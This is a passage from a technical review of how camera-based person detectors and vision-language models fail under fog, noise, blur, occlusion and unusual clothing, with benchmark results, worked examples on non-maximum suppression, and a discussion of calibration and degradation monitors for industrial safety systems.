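| Mean of all 14 corruptions | 41.0 | 56.4 |

Retraining greatly improved the detector's results on clean, pixelated and blurred images but worsened them under fog, snow and brightness changes. When contrast was very low, the retrained detector found nothing. Medeiros and colleagues suggest that contrast matters so much because infrared images have little of it to begin with. A furnace in the picture also lowers contrast, so it could have a similar effect.

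The pedestrians were still detectable in the low-contrast images. Medeiros and colleagues made a third version of the detector by retraining only the final layers and leaving the backbone unchanged, and it scored 51.5 on these images and 91.8 on clean ones. The score of zero therefore occurred because retraining the backbone made the detector fail to use information that was still in the images.

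Tests on clean data would not have revealed the problem or distinguished good copies of the detector from bad ones. The retrained detector's score on clean data varied by only about 0.9 points between training runs, while its score in fog varied by about 10.

The pattern also depends on the camera and the severity level. Medeiros and colleagues tested a second dataset, from an infrared camera on a car, only at level 2 because its images were already low quality. The contrast change lowered the retrained detector's score by about 2 points on this dataset, while shot noise lowered it from 77.6 to 15.7.

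### Vision-language models

General vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text, are a possible alternative to dedicated detectors. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested eleven models with openly available weights under 133 kinds and levels of image change. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, most changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Strong dimming lowered it by 1.6 percentage points on average, while slight frosted-glass blur, which looks much milder, lowered it by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion.

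Accuracy on such questions overstates how much the models rely on the image. Molmo2-8B, one of the eleven, answered 88.4 percent of the questions correctly with the picture and about 40 percent without it. The picture therefore added about 48 points, and the most damaging image change removed 34 of them, or 70 percent. *Latent Denoising Improves Visual Alignment in Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports that noise at the highest severity level lowered another model's accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, only from 61.9 to 57.4 percent. A model can answer many such questions using large objects and general knowledge, whereas a person detector may have to find someone 20 pixels tall.

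RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture, is closer to detection. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026), accuracy on it fell from 92.7 percent to 56.8 percent under the strongest blur, not far above guessing. Even when the outlines of objects were no longer recognisable, the models often repeated the answer they had given for the sharp image instead of reporting that they could not tell. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) found a similar pattern in four models, with accuracy declining gently under moderate blur and collapsing under heavy blur. A test that used only moderate blur could easily miss the collapse. The models in these studies are much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the percentages may not apply to the larger models.

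### How degradation disrupts a network

Training adjusts a network's filters to reduce errors on images that are mostly clean. Suppose one filter responds to the edge between a jacket and the wall behind it. At 50 metres in the fog example, the contrast at that edge falls to a twentieth of its usual value, and so does the filter's response. An ideal observer would lower its threshold to allow for the fog, but the network's later layers apply the same fixed weights and process the weak response as if there were almost no edge.

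Many networks lose further accuracy because they recognise objects largely by texture, such as fur or the weave of a fabric, and less by overall shape. Blur removes texture first. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites work by Geirhos and colleagues that links this texture bias to sensitivity to blur. Michaelis and colleagues describe an experiment by the same group that supports the link. The group trained a network on images whose textures they had replaced with those of paintings, which forced it to rely more on shape, and it became more robust to several kinds of corruption.

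Spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness changes across an image, describes the same effect more exactly. A nearby worker's outline is mostly low-frequency content because it extends over many pixels, while the weave of the worker's vest is high-frequency content because it changes from one pixel to the next. Photographs contain much more contrast at low frequencies than at high ones, but random pixel noise is equally strong at all frequencies. Noise therefore obscures the weave at a much lower level than it obscures the outline, and a network that depends on the weave fails at that lower level.

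Pathak and colleagues recorded the features that clean and heavily pixelated images produced at four depths in the backbones of three detectors, then plotted them in two dimensions. In the early layers, clean and pixelated images formed separate clusters. The clusters overlapped much more in the deeper layers, so the later stages had partly compensated for the damage. Overlapping clusters show only that the two groups of images have similar features overall. An individual worker's features may still have changed too much for the detector to recognise that worker.

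This can happen when corruption makes a network's outputs for different images more alike. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* reports that Bao and colleagues found this effect in CLIP, a widely used image encoder, both within and between classes. Suppose a feature averages 10 for people and 0 for pallets on clean images, and the network has learned to report a person when the feature is above 5. If dust changes the averages to 4 and 1, people and pallets remain distinguishable, but the network will miss most of the people.

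In Pathak and colleagues' test, detectors lost a larger share of their accuracy on small objects than on large ones, because small objects have fewer pixels to lose. Each severity level of pixelation halves the image's width and height before enlarging it again. At level 3, an object 96 pixels wide retains the detail of 12 pixels, and one 32 pixels wide retains only 4. A class's robustness had almost no correlation with how often the class appeared in the dataset (0.02), but a moderate one with the average size of its objects (0.52 under pixelation).

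Test images with large objects can therefore make a detector seem more robust than it is. About 42 percent of the objects in COCO measure no more than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with about 10 percent in ODinW-13, another common test set. Detectors tested on both kept nearly twice as large a share of their accuracy on ODinW-13 as on COCO, though the number of objects in each scene also contributes to the difference. A camera high on a factory wall produces images more like those in COCO, because people at the far end of the hall appear small.

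Describing the degradation in the text prompt does not help much. When Pathak and colleagues added to the prompts that the image was low-resolution, the accuracy of GLIP, an open-vocabulary detector, hardly changed. The image features are already damaged by the time the network combines them with the text.

### People, networks and different kinds of noise

Geirhos and colleagues compared people and networks on degraded images in 2018. According to a summary by Michaelis and colleagues, the networks' accuracy fell much faster than people's as the degradation grew stronger, across a broad range of corruptions. Training on one type of degradation did not improve performance on the others. Hendrycks and Dietterich report an earlier comparison by Dodge and Karam, in which people did better even than networks trained on the same noise and blur used in the test.

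Training a classifier on one type of noise can make it more robust to another, so a developer may not need training images for every kind of sensor noise on a site. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of one classifier on different types of noise and blur and tested each copy on the others. Under Gaussian noise, the standard copy kept 81 percent of its accuracy, while a copy trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, kept 99 percent. Training on one type of blur likewise raised the share kept under the other three from between 61 and 80 percent to between 89 and 98 percent.

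Their classifier only had to distinguish five broad groups of animals, an easy task that may explain part, but probably not all, of the disagreement with Geirhos and colleagues. In *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) repeated the exercise with 100 classes and all the ImageNet-C corruptions. For each pair of corruptions, they calculated how much of the benefit of training on one also came from training on the other. A score of 1 means the benefit carries over fully, and 0 means none of it does. The earlier figures for Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise give a score of about 1 by this formula.

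With 100 classes, the noise types again overlapped strongly. Noise, blur, pixelation and JPEG compression, which all damage fine texture, also overlapped with one another, but less. Laugros and colleagues connect this to a 2019 study by Yin and colleagues, which found that robustness to one corruption of high-frequency content tends to go with robustness to others. Fog, brightness and contrast changes mainly alter broad areas of the image, and robustness to high-frequency corruptions helps less against them. Training one network on deliberately difficult noise cut its corruption error by 21 points on noise, blur and pixelation, but by only 5 on the remaining ImageNet-C corruptions. Good results under sensor noise are therefore weak evidence of good results in dust.

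People's lead over networks has shrunk since 2018. In *Partial Success in Closing the Gap between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), Geirhos and colleagues compared 90 people with a range of newer classifiers, some of them trained on up to a billion images. The best networks did better than people on most of the distorted image sets, although the people saw each image only briefly. The networks still failed on different images than people did, and tended to fail on the same images as one another. A person is therefore more useful as a check on a network than a second network with the same error rate would be.

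### Model size, backbone and training data

The 2021 results suggest that larger networks and more data might solve the problem, and the evidence on detectors partly supports this. Michaelis and colleagues compared detectors with different backbones and detection heads, the parts that turn features into boxes. The table gives their COCO results, again averaged over all 15 corruptions and five levels.

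| Detector | Backbone | Clean AP | AP under corruption | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 36.3 | 18.2 | 18.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 (larger) | 41.3 | 23.4 | 17.9 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 20.7 | 20.5 |

The second and third detectors are equally accurate on clean images. Both outperform the first, one because it has a larger backbone and the other because it has a more elaborate head. Only the detector with the larger backbone kept its full advantage on degraded images. Michaelis and colleagues conclude that a better head cannot extract more information once the backbone's features are badly impaired.

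In the newer comparison by Pathak and colleagues, a detector's total size correlated fairly strongly with the share of accuracy it kept, with correlations of 0.68 under pixelation, 0.78 in hot air and 0.77 under motion blur. The size of the dataset used for its initial training correlated less strongly, at 0.35 to 0.42. The largest detectors were also mostly those with transformer backbones, which can directly relate distant parts of an image, so the correlation with size partly reflects the type of backbone.

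Comparisons within one model family help to separate the effects of size and architecture. Under pixelation, the smallest YOLO-World model kept 14 percent of its accuracy and the largest kept 27 percent, so size alone helped only modestly. In the GLEE family, replacing the ResNet-50 backbone with the Swin-L transformer raised the accuracy kept from 50 to 70 percent. EVA-02, with 303 million parameters against Swin-L's 195 million, raised it to 84 percent. In hot air and under motion blur, the two transformers performed about equally despite the difference in size.

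More training data of the usual kind did not have the same effect. After GLEE-Pro's first training stage, two more stages with additional datasets raised its score from 50.8 to 61.7 on clean images and from 44.7 to 51.8 on pixelated ones. The pixelated score rose only because the detector had become better overall, and the share of its clean score that it kept under pixelation fell from 88 to 84 percent. Hendrycks and Dietterich had found the same pattern among early classifiers.

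In vision-language models too, Saxena and colleagues found no consistent relation between robustness and the number of parameters. Under the worst image change, the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL lost 26 points and the 30-billion-parameter version lost 29.

A better backbone is therefore probably the most useful single choice a developer can make before considering noise-augmented training. Even so, the best detectors in Pathak and colleagues' comparison still lost about half their accuracy in hot air. Large transformers also need more computing power than small convolutional networks, which limits their use in a vehicle that has to analyse ten or more images per second.

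### What the benchmarks leave out

Severity levels have no common unit, and Becker and colleagues measured large mismatches between them. At level 3, ImageNet-C fog changes a typical pixel by about 24 percent of the full brightness range, while JPEG compression changes it by about 5 percent. Level 1 of the ImageNet-C version of Gaussian blur is about as strong as level 3 of the image-quality version. Some scales do not rise steadily. Elastic distortion changes pixels more at level 1 than at level 5, and a simulated broken sensor produces almost the same error at all five levels.

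Pixel error can't replace these levels. Brightening a whole picture changes every pixel but leaves the outlines intact, while pixelation changes most pixels only slightly and can erase a distant person from the image.

Artificial degradations also simplify the physics. ImageNet-C adds noise to a finished picture, while in a camera the noise arises before the software processes the image. The benchmark's fog is a random pattern laid over the photograph, so, unlike real fog, it hides a worker at 5 metres as much as one at 50. Foggy Cityscapes, a set of street scenes with more realistic artificial fog, accounts for distance, but its densest setting (β = 0.02 per metre) still lets through 37 percent of the light from an object 50 metres away, compared with 5 percent in the earlier example.

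Photographs of real bad weather avoid these simplifications, but there is rarely a clean picture of the same scene for comparison. On BDD-100K, a large collection of driving videos, Pathak and colleagues measured a score of 43.4 for GLIP under partly cloudy skies and 46.6 in fog. Fog does not help a detector, so the foggy pictures presumably showed easier scenes. In tests by Michaelis and colleagues, detectors that did better under artificial corruption also did better in real rain and snow. Artificial-corruption benchmarks are therefore useful for ranking detectors, but the size of the loss at a particular site remains uncertain.

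A benchmark also covers only the degradations its designers chose. ImageNet-C contains three types of noise and four of blur but nothing that blocks part of the view. Laugros and colleagues took four networks known for good ImageNet-C results and tested them on pictures partly hidden by a plain square. Three of them did worse than an ordinary ResNet-50. DeepAugment, which had the best results on noise and blur, had a corruption error of 72 on these pictures, compared with 63 for the ResNet-50. Mud on a lens blocks the view in much the same way, so a developer who chose a network by its ImageNet-C score could get one that performs worse with a dirty camera.

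An average can hide failure in a single condition. The retrained infrared detector's mean of 56.4 includes a score of zero under low contrast. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions weighted by how often each occurs in the real world, but their benchmark gives its 15 corruptions equal weight. A foundry where hot metal lowers the contrast in every shift would need to give low contrast much more weight. Even a correct weighting would not be enough for a safety function, because good performance on clear days does not protect a worker who enters the danger zone on a dusty day. Most benchmarks also apply one degradation at a time, but a tunnel can be dark and dusty while the vehicle carrying the camera shakes.

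Finally, confidence scores can fall across the board without lowering mAP. Becker and colleagues followed common practice and counted every box with a confidence score above 0.001. Suppose a detector finds ten people with scores between 0.5 and 0.95, and dust halves every score, including those of the false boxes. The order of the boxes stays the same, so AP does not change. But a machine that reacts only to scores of 0.5 or more would have found all ten people before and would now find none, since the highest score is 0.475.

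A drop in mAP can also overstate the danger. Under strong pixelation, detectors often merge several neighbouring objects into one large box, which lowers mAP sharply but would usually still trigger a stop. When mAP halves, the machine may therefore miss many more people or hardly any more. To find out which, developers have to count misses at the threshold the machine uses, separately for each condition expected on the site.

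## How clutter, occlusion and unusual appearance hide objects

Detectors also miss people in sharp, well-lit images. A stack of pallets may cover most of a worker, or the worker may wear something that never appeared in the training images.

### Hidden parts, mixed features and misleading context

A network recognises a person largely from a combination of parts. In a simplified model, it starts at −3 points and adds 2 points each for a head, for shoulders with arms, and for legs. It then converts the total s into a confidence score of 1/(1 + e^−s). A fully visible worker has a total of 3 and a score of 0.95. If pallets hide the legs, the total falls to 1 and the score to 0.73. If only the head is visible, the total is −1 and the score is 0.27, so a network with a threshold of 0.5 discards the detection.

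Carried objects have a similar effect. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning*, review camera-based methods for protecting pedestrians and cyclists. They note that cardboard boxes and luggage change people's outlines and cover their torsos, so detectors often treat them as background or assign them the wrong class. Detectors can also miss wheelchair users, who sit low in the picture, or confuse them with small vehicles and fixed obstacles. A worker pushing a loaded trolley or sitting on a low stool poses much the same problem.

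The background also mixes into the features. Every value in a feature map summarises a patch of the image, and the patch rarely contains only the worker. In the earlier example, a feature averages 10 on people and 0 on pallets, with a threshold of 5. If the worker fills 40 percent of the patch and pallets fill the rest, a plain average gives 4, and the network misses the worker. Real networks weight some parts of a patch more than others, which reduces the problem for large objects. An arm reaching past a machine guard remains hard to detect, because almost every patch that contains the arm is mostly machine.

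Context can mislead a network even when the whole person is visible. Training reinforces any pattern that predicts the labels, including patterns in the surroundings. Kurzidem and colleagues warn that if all the good examples were recorded in daylight and all the bad ones at night, a network trained on them may not work well in other conditions. This kind of error is more dangerous in a robot cell. If the rules forbid anyone to enter while the arm is moving, nearly all training images with people will show the arm at rest. A network could then learn to treat a moving arm as a sign that the cell is empty, and fail to detect a person who needs the robot to stop. Developers who anticipate this problem can stage such scenes with a mannequin.

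### How non-maximum suppression deletes a worker

Sometimes the network finds a worker and the software then deletes the box. Non-maximum suppression, the step that removes duplicates, works through the boxes of one class as follows:

1. Sort the boxes by confidence score.
2. Keep the box with the highest score.
3. Delete every remaining box whose IoU with that box exceeds a fixed limit.
4. Repeat from step 2 with the boxes that are left.

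Suppose two workers stand almost in line with the camera, and each has a box 60 pixels wide and 180 high. The front worker's box has a score of 0.92. The rear worker's box is 15 pixels further right and has a score of 0.81. The network also outputs a duplicate box for the front worker, 4 pixels to the right of the first, with a score of 0.88. The duplicate has an IoU of 0.88 with the front worker's first box, and the rear worker's box has an IoU of 0.60 with it. If the IoU limit is 0.5, the software deletes both the duplicate and the rear worker's box and reports one person.

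Raising the limit to 0.7 would keep the rear worker's box. It would also keep a misplaced duplicate 12 pixels to the right, whose IoU is 0.67, and the software would then report a person who does not exist. The rule uses only the class, score and position of each box, so it cannot distinguish a misplaced duplicate from the box of a second person nearby.

For two boxes of equal height and equal width w, one shifted sideways by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). A limit of 0.5 deletes the second box if the shift is less than a third of the width, and a limit of 0.7 deletes it if the shift is less than about 18 percent. For workers 60 centimetres wide at the same distance from the camera, these shifts are 20 and about 11 centimetres. The error mainly affects people who stand one behind the other, as in a narrow aisle with a camera at head height. They would appear further apart from a camera mounted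 high on the wall. The error does not affect people who stand shoulder to shoulder facing the camera.

In a robot cell, deleting the rear worker's box is often harmless because the front worker's box still stops the arm. It becomes dangerous when the software acts on where workers are or how many there are. If the front worker stands just outside the protected zone and the rear worker just inside it, the software deletes the only box that should have triggered the stop. A cell that restarts once everyone it counted has left could restart with the rear worker still inside.

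Several newer detectors work without non-maximum suppression. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them, DETR, a transformer detector from Facebook AI Research, and its faster successor RT-DETR. RF-DETR belongs to the same family, and YOLO26 skips the step in its default branch. Training for these detectors pairs each labelled person with exactly one prediction and penalises every further box on that person. The network can learn to use image content, such as a second head, to decide whether two boxes show one person or two. It may still merge two workers if its training images rarely showed people so close together. A developer can correct that by adding more examples, which would not change non-maximum suppression because it is a fixed geometric rule.

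### Crowded scenes under noise

Crowding and image degradation often occur together, and Pathak and colleagues tested the combination on pixelated COCO images. Almost all the detectors they tested kept most of their accuracy on images with a single object. The share of accuracy they kept began to fall above about three objects per image and levelled off at around ten. About half the images in ODinW-13 contain only one object, versus about 12 percent in COCO, which helps explain why detectors seem more robust on ODinW-13.

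Size may explain part of this, since twenty people fit into one photograph only if each is small. Pathak and colleagues plotted size and number separately, so their results do not show how much each contributes.

They also grouped objects by how much their boxes overlapped and were surprised to find that overlap made hardly any difference to robustness. This seems to contradict studies that find occlusion harmful, including one by Vassilev and colleagues at NIST, the US standards institute. They ran five detectors on mostly simulated drives towards a stop sign and averaged the detectors' confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The detectors disagreed more when the sign was partly covered, and performance dropped when it was partly covered in bad weather. Fog and low sun had the largest effect overall, and every problem grew with distance from the sign.

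Pathak and colleagues divide accuracy on degraded images by accuracy on clean ones, which can hide the effect of occlusion. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of freestanding workers in clean images and 60 percent in pixelated ones, but only 45 and 30 percent of workers behind pallets. The ratio is two thirds in both cases, even though the detector misses 70 percent of the workers behind pallets in pixelated images. Vassilev and colleagues average the scores themselves, so their result still reflects the harm that an obstruction does in clear weather.

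Box overlap is also a crude measure of occlusion. An object in front may be fully visible even when its box overlaps another. If a worker stands partly behind a lorry, and the worker's 50-by-150-pixel box lies inside the lorry's 400-by-300 box, the IoU of the two boxes is only 0.06, however little of the worker is visible. COCO has no labels for pallets or pillars, so the measure misses occlusion by them, and the finding gives little reassurance about a worker behind a stack of goods.

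Noise and occlusion can strongly reinforce each other. In the fog example, the ideal observer misses 3 percent of workers at 82 metres, where a worker covers 446 pixels and d′ is 6.2. If pallets hide three quarters of those pixels, d′ halves to 3.1 and the miss rate rises to about 88 percent, even if the observer knows which part is visible. At 50 metres, the same pallets reduce d′ from 69 to about 35, and the observer still finds practically everyone. A system could therefore do well in tests of occlusion in clear air and of fog without obstacles, yet miss most workers when fog and obstacles occur together.

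### Objects that resemble their background

A worker in grey overalls against a concrete wall may be hard to find even when fully visible, and dust on the overalls makes them match the wall more closely. Research on this problem mostly uses photographs of camouflaged animals. *COD10K-C* (Sayem, 2026) applied eight artificial degradations at five severity levels to 2,026 such photographs and tested four networks on them.

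These networks mark the object's pixels instead of drawing a box. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the marked region and the true one, divided by the sum of the two areas. It runs from 0 to 1. The table gives averages over the five levels.

| Network | Clean | Fog | Gaussian noise | Gaussian blur | Motion blur | Mean of all 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SINet-v2 | 0.734 | 0.730 | 0.566 | 0.580 | 0.549 | 0.644 |
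| ZoomNet | 0.699 | 0.673 | 0.531 | 0.508 | 0.523 | 0.593 |
| PFNet | 0.681 | 0.653 | 0.477 | 0.484 | 0.530 | 0.573 |
| RobustCODLite | 0.685 | 0.675 | 0.566 | 0.583 | 0.614 | 0.632 |

SINet-v2 lost a quarter of its score under motion blur and almost nothing in fog. According to Sayem, this is because camouflaged objects differ from their surroundings mainly in fine texture and at their edges, which blur and noise destroy but an even change in brightness preserves. Sayem's own network, RobustCODLite, did best under motion blur, but Sayem had trained it on the same eight types of degradation used in the test.

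The retrained infrared detector showed the opposite pattern, with far larger losses at low contrast than under motion blur. The two tests used different severity levels, but the results suggest that the most harmful degradation depends on what distinguishes the object from its background. A warm person in a thermal image stands out by brightness, so low contrast makes the person hard to detect. Blur from a vibrating camera may be more harmful when a dusty worker stands in front of a dusty wall.

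The good results in fog come from simulated fog that is far milder than the fog in the hall example. The benchmark blends the photograph with white, and even at the highest level it keeps 56 percent of the contrast and adds no noise. Sayem did not apply the degradations to objects that stand out, so the study cannot show how much of the loss is due to camouflage.

### Three kinds of missed worker

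In their robot cell, Kurzidem and colleagues sorted the dangerous misses into three groups:

| Group | Example | Likely cause | Countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A person carrying a box that covers most of the body | Too few visible parts | Several cameras; networks that detect body parts or joints |
| Unusual pose | A person bending down to tie a shoe | Training images mostly show people standing or walking | Motion detection; training images with more poses |
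| Unexpected appearance | A person in a fire protection suit | Training images contain little protective clothing | Training images with more kinds of clothing |

The team chose three ceiling cameras as its first remedy for occlusion. A box that hides a worker from one camera often leaves the worker visible to another. The extra cameras help much less with the fire suit, because all three record the same suit and send their images to networks with the same gap in their training.

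To detect people in unusual poses, the team added conventional motion-detection software, which needs no training images and does not depend on what a person looks like. It can detect a crouching worker who moves, but both methods may miss a worker who has collapsed and lies still, because the pose is unusual and there is no motion. The software also reacts to the robot arm and to passing transport vehicles, which are supposed to be allowed in the cell. If engineers use the detector to decide which movements to ignore, the motion software will depend on the detector it was meant to back up.

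Adding training images is the most direct remedy for unusual poses and clothing, provided that developers know which ones are missing. A plant can photograph its own suits, helmets and respirators, but it is harder to anticipate contractors with different equipment, or firefighters who may be kneeling, fully covered and half hidden by smoke at the same time.

### Reflective clothing

Clothing meant to make people visible can hide them from a detector. Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested this in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester at 40 kilometres per hour towards an adult mannequin crossing the road at night. All three cars used cameras to detect pedestrians, and two also had radar.

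The mannequin wore black clothing, white clothing, a reflective running jacket over black clothing, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and major joints. Strips in these places help human drivers recognise a person's walking movements. Kidd and Spivey tested each outfit under three levels of street lighting (0, 10 and 20 lux), with the mannequin crossing from each side of the road. They added two conditions with high beams, for 26 in all, and ran up to three trials in each.

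The cars hit the mannequin in 59 percent of 167 trials. The Subaru hit it in 2 percent of its trials, the Honda in 84 percent and the Mazda in 88 percent. With street lighting, the Honda slowed for a mannequin in plain black or white, but never for one with the jacket or the strips. The Mazda's results on low beams varied more. The table gives its average reduction in speed before impact. An average below 100 percent means the car hit the mannequin at least once.

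| Clothing | No street lighting | 10 lux | 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| Black with reflective jacket | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Black with reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The jacket improved the Mazda's performance on an unlit road but worsened it on a well-lit one, and the strips stopped the car from braking at all. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the cars' software may have registered the strips as separate fragments rather than one human form. They also suspect that standard test mannequins encourage manufacturers to develop software for a narrow range of appearances. Three cars are too few to show how common the problem is. Kidd and Spivey also left open whether real safety clothing, which puts the strips on bright fluorescent fabric, might keep the body's outline intact.

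Hesse (2026), in *ADAC-Studie*, reports night tests of six cars by ADAC, a German motoring club. All six stopped in time for an adult dummy in an ordinary safety vest, but almost all braked too late or not at all when the dummy wore standard reflective workwear. All six also recognised a child dummy in dark clothing, but nearly all failed when it wore reflective clothing and a school bag. ADAC set a separate test speed for each car, so the results cannot be used to rank the models.

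Reflective material alone cannot be the cause, because the vest caused no problems. The arrangement of the strips may matter, since workwear often has them on the arms and legs, much like the outfit that the Honda and the Mazda failed to recognise. ADAC suspects the software that classifies road users more than the sensors, and expects that updates could fix many of the failures. The Subaru's results support this, because it is a production car and already recognised the mannequin in every outfit.

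Pedestrian crash prevention systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), although Kidd and Spivey cite earlier research that found no such benefit on unlit roads at night. Nearly everyone in a factory or mine wears reflective clothing on every shift, so acceptance tests for a person detector there should use the site's own workwear and lamps.

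### Steam, shadows and equipment reported as people

The features that reveal a half-hidden worker also occur on things that are not people. In the points example, overalls hanging on a hook have arms and legs but no head. They get 1 point and a score of 0.73, the same as a worker whose legs are behind pallets, so any threshold that accepts the worker also accepts the overalls.

Shadows, reflections and steam can be mistaken for people. A shadow on the floor can have a complete human outline, and polished steel can reflect a person who is standing somewhere safe. Steam hides people as fog does, but the edge of a drifting plume can also resemble pale clothing, and a plume at body temperature can look like a person in a thermal image. Motion detection does not prevent these errors, because shadows and steam also move. Depth images help with shadows, which lie flat on the floor, but less with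 steam, which can return its own echo. Radar does not record outlines, but it can produce similar false detections, called ghosts.

False alarms of this kind tend to recur in the same place. Overalls on a hook, for example, will stop the machine repeatedly until someone moves them. Staff may prefer to exclude that part of the image from detection, which ends the needless stops but also prevents the detector from reporting a worker who stands beside the hook.

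Developers can instead add pictures of the overalls to the training data as examples of background. The network may learn to give less weight to clothing without a visible head, which also lowers the score of a worker whose head is behind a beam. PFNet, one of the networks that Sayem tested, has a component for removing background regions that resemble the target. Under Gaussian noise, PFNet kept 70 percent of its score on clean images, compared with 76 percent for ZoomNet and 77 percent for SINet-v2, although it did slightly better than both under motion blur. Sayem suspects that the component needs clear foreground features. After adding a filter against false alarms, developers therefore need to recount misses on both clean and degraded images.

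## Why failures go unnoticed: confidence scores and degradation monitors

A detector that misses a worker in dust would be less dangerous if its output warned of a problem, because the machine could then slow down or stop. The detector's confidence score is an unreliable warning in degraded images, and a missed worker has no score at all. Some developers therefore add a degradation monitor, which checks whether the sensor input is still good enough for the detector to be reliable.

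### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match how often it is right. Of all the boxes with a score near 0.8, about 80 percent should contain the object. To measure the mismatch, evaluators sort the boxes into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of boxes, and nₘ is the number in bin m. A bin's accuracy is the share of its boxes that are correct, and its confidence is the average score of all its boxes. Suppose a person detector outputs 100 boxes on clear images of a production hall and 100 on dusty ones.

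| Average score | Clear: boxes | Clear: right | Gap | Dusty: boxes | Dusty: right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 20 | 11 (55%) | 0.05 | 40 | 16 (40%) | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 24 (80%) | 0.00 | 40 | 22 (55%) | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 46 (92%) | 0.03 | 20 | 15 (75%) | 0.20 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.025 on the clear images and 0.22 on the dusty ones. Dust lowers the average confidence score from 0.84 to 0.75, but it lowers the share of correct boxes much more, from 81 to 53 percent.

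A low ECE does not make the scores useful. If the detector gave every dusty box a score of 0.53, the fraction of those boxes that are right, its ECE would be zero, but the scores would not help tell right boxes from wrong ones.

### Calibration under distribution shift

Developers often correct calibration after training with temperature scaling. The software divides the network's raw total s by a constant T before converting it into a score, and the developers choose T so that the scores fit a set of labelled images. In the example, a T of about 1.2 would correct the top scores on clear images, lowering 0.95 to 0.92, but the same boxes in dust would need a T of about 2.7. No value of T would correct the lowest row, because those boxes are right only 40 percent of the time and dividing s cannot bring a score from above 0.5 to below it.

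Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested calibration under shift on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They applied ImageNet-C corruptions to the test images of several classifiers and found that calibration worsened as severity increased, for every method of estimating uncertainty they tested. Good calibration on clean images was a poor guide to calibration on degraded ones. Temperature scaling, for example, worked well on clean images but fell behind other methods under strong corruption. Ensembles, which average the outputs of several separately trained networks, usually gave the best results.

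Newer work extends the question to detectors, which can also be wrong about an object's position. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors that estimate the uncertainty of their bounding boxes, built by combining three architectures with three training objectives. On degraded images, one objective tended to produce overconfident detectors, another often gave vague uncertainty estimates, and the third was more balanced.

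### A missed object has no score

ECE is calculated only from the boxes that a detector outputs, so people it misses do not affect the result. In the dusty images above, 53 boxes were right, and the ECE would be 0.22 whether the images showed 60 people or 600. Even perfect calibration would therefore not show how many workers the detector missed.

For a person detector in a robot cell, the lack of a score for a missed person matters more than a wrong score. The cell is usually empty, so the detector normally returns an empty list, and it returns the same empty list when dust hides a worker. To catch this failure, a rule that stops the arm when confidence is low would have to treat an empty list as low confidence, which would also stop the arm whenever nobody is there.

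Becker and colleagues express the problem as a product of two factors:

reliability of the output = P(output | image) × P(image is acceptable)

The detector's scores cover only the first factor. Suppose the detector is 99 percent sure that the floor is empty, but there is only a 30 percent chance that the image is good enough to show a worker. The product is about 0.3, which is far too low to keep the arm moving. The second factor has to come from something other than the detector's list of boxes.

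### Detectors of unfamiliar input

Many researchers have tried to estimate this second factor with out-of-distribution detection, which looks for input unlike the training data. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects of an unknown class from two forms of distribution shift, unusual content and degraded images. A dog, for example, belongs to an unknown class if the network was trained only on vehicles and people. Noise filtering or a backup sensor can help with degraded images but not with unusual content.

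A common method stores the features of the training images and measures how far a new image lies from its nearest neighbours among them. Suppose clean images of the hall lie up to 10 units away, depending on what they show, and the threshold for flagging an image is set at 10. A new model of forklift produces a distance of 14 and is flagged, although it is harmless. A dust cloud adds 3 units to an image that would otherwise lie at 5, so the dusty image is accepted at 8.

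This outcome is likely because a detector is trained to give similar features to a person in good and slightly poor light, and different features to people and forklifts, so its features vary more with content than with image quality. Methods that estimate how probable an image is, given the training data, have a similar weakness. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which such models gave clean images of new scenes a low probability and degraded images a comparatively high one, because the simple pixel statistics of the degraded images still resembled those of the training data.

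Unfamiliarity is also only loosely related to danger. Ferreira and colleagues point out that some unfamiliar inputs are harmless and some familiar ones lead to errors, and argue for judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions. A monitor trained on images containing many pallets may classify an image of a worker half hidden behind pallets as familiar.

### How a degradation monitor works

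Becker and colleagues built a monitor that responds to image quality and largely ignores content. It is a small additional network that runs beside an ordinary detector, and it works as follows:

1. The monitor takes feature maps from several depths of the detector's backbone, because faint noise shows mainly in the early layers while severe degradation also changes the later ones.
2. It condenses them into one short list of numbers, a vector z of length 1.
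3. It compares z with a reference vector μ, the clean prototype, which represents the average of many clean images.
4. It reports degradation if the distance between the two exceeds a threshold τ.

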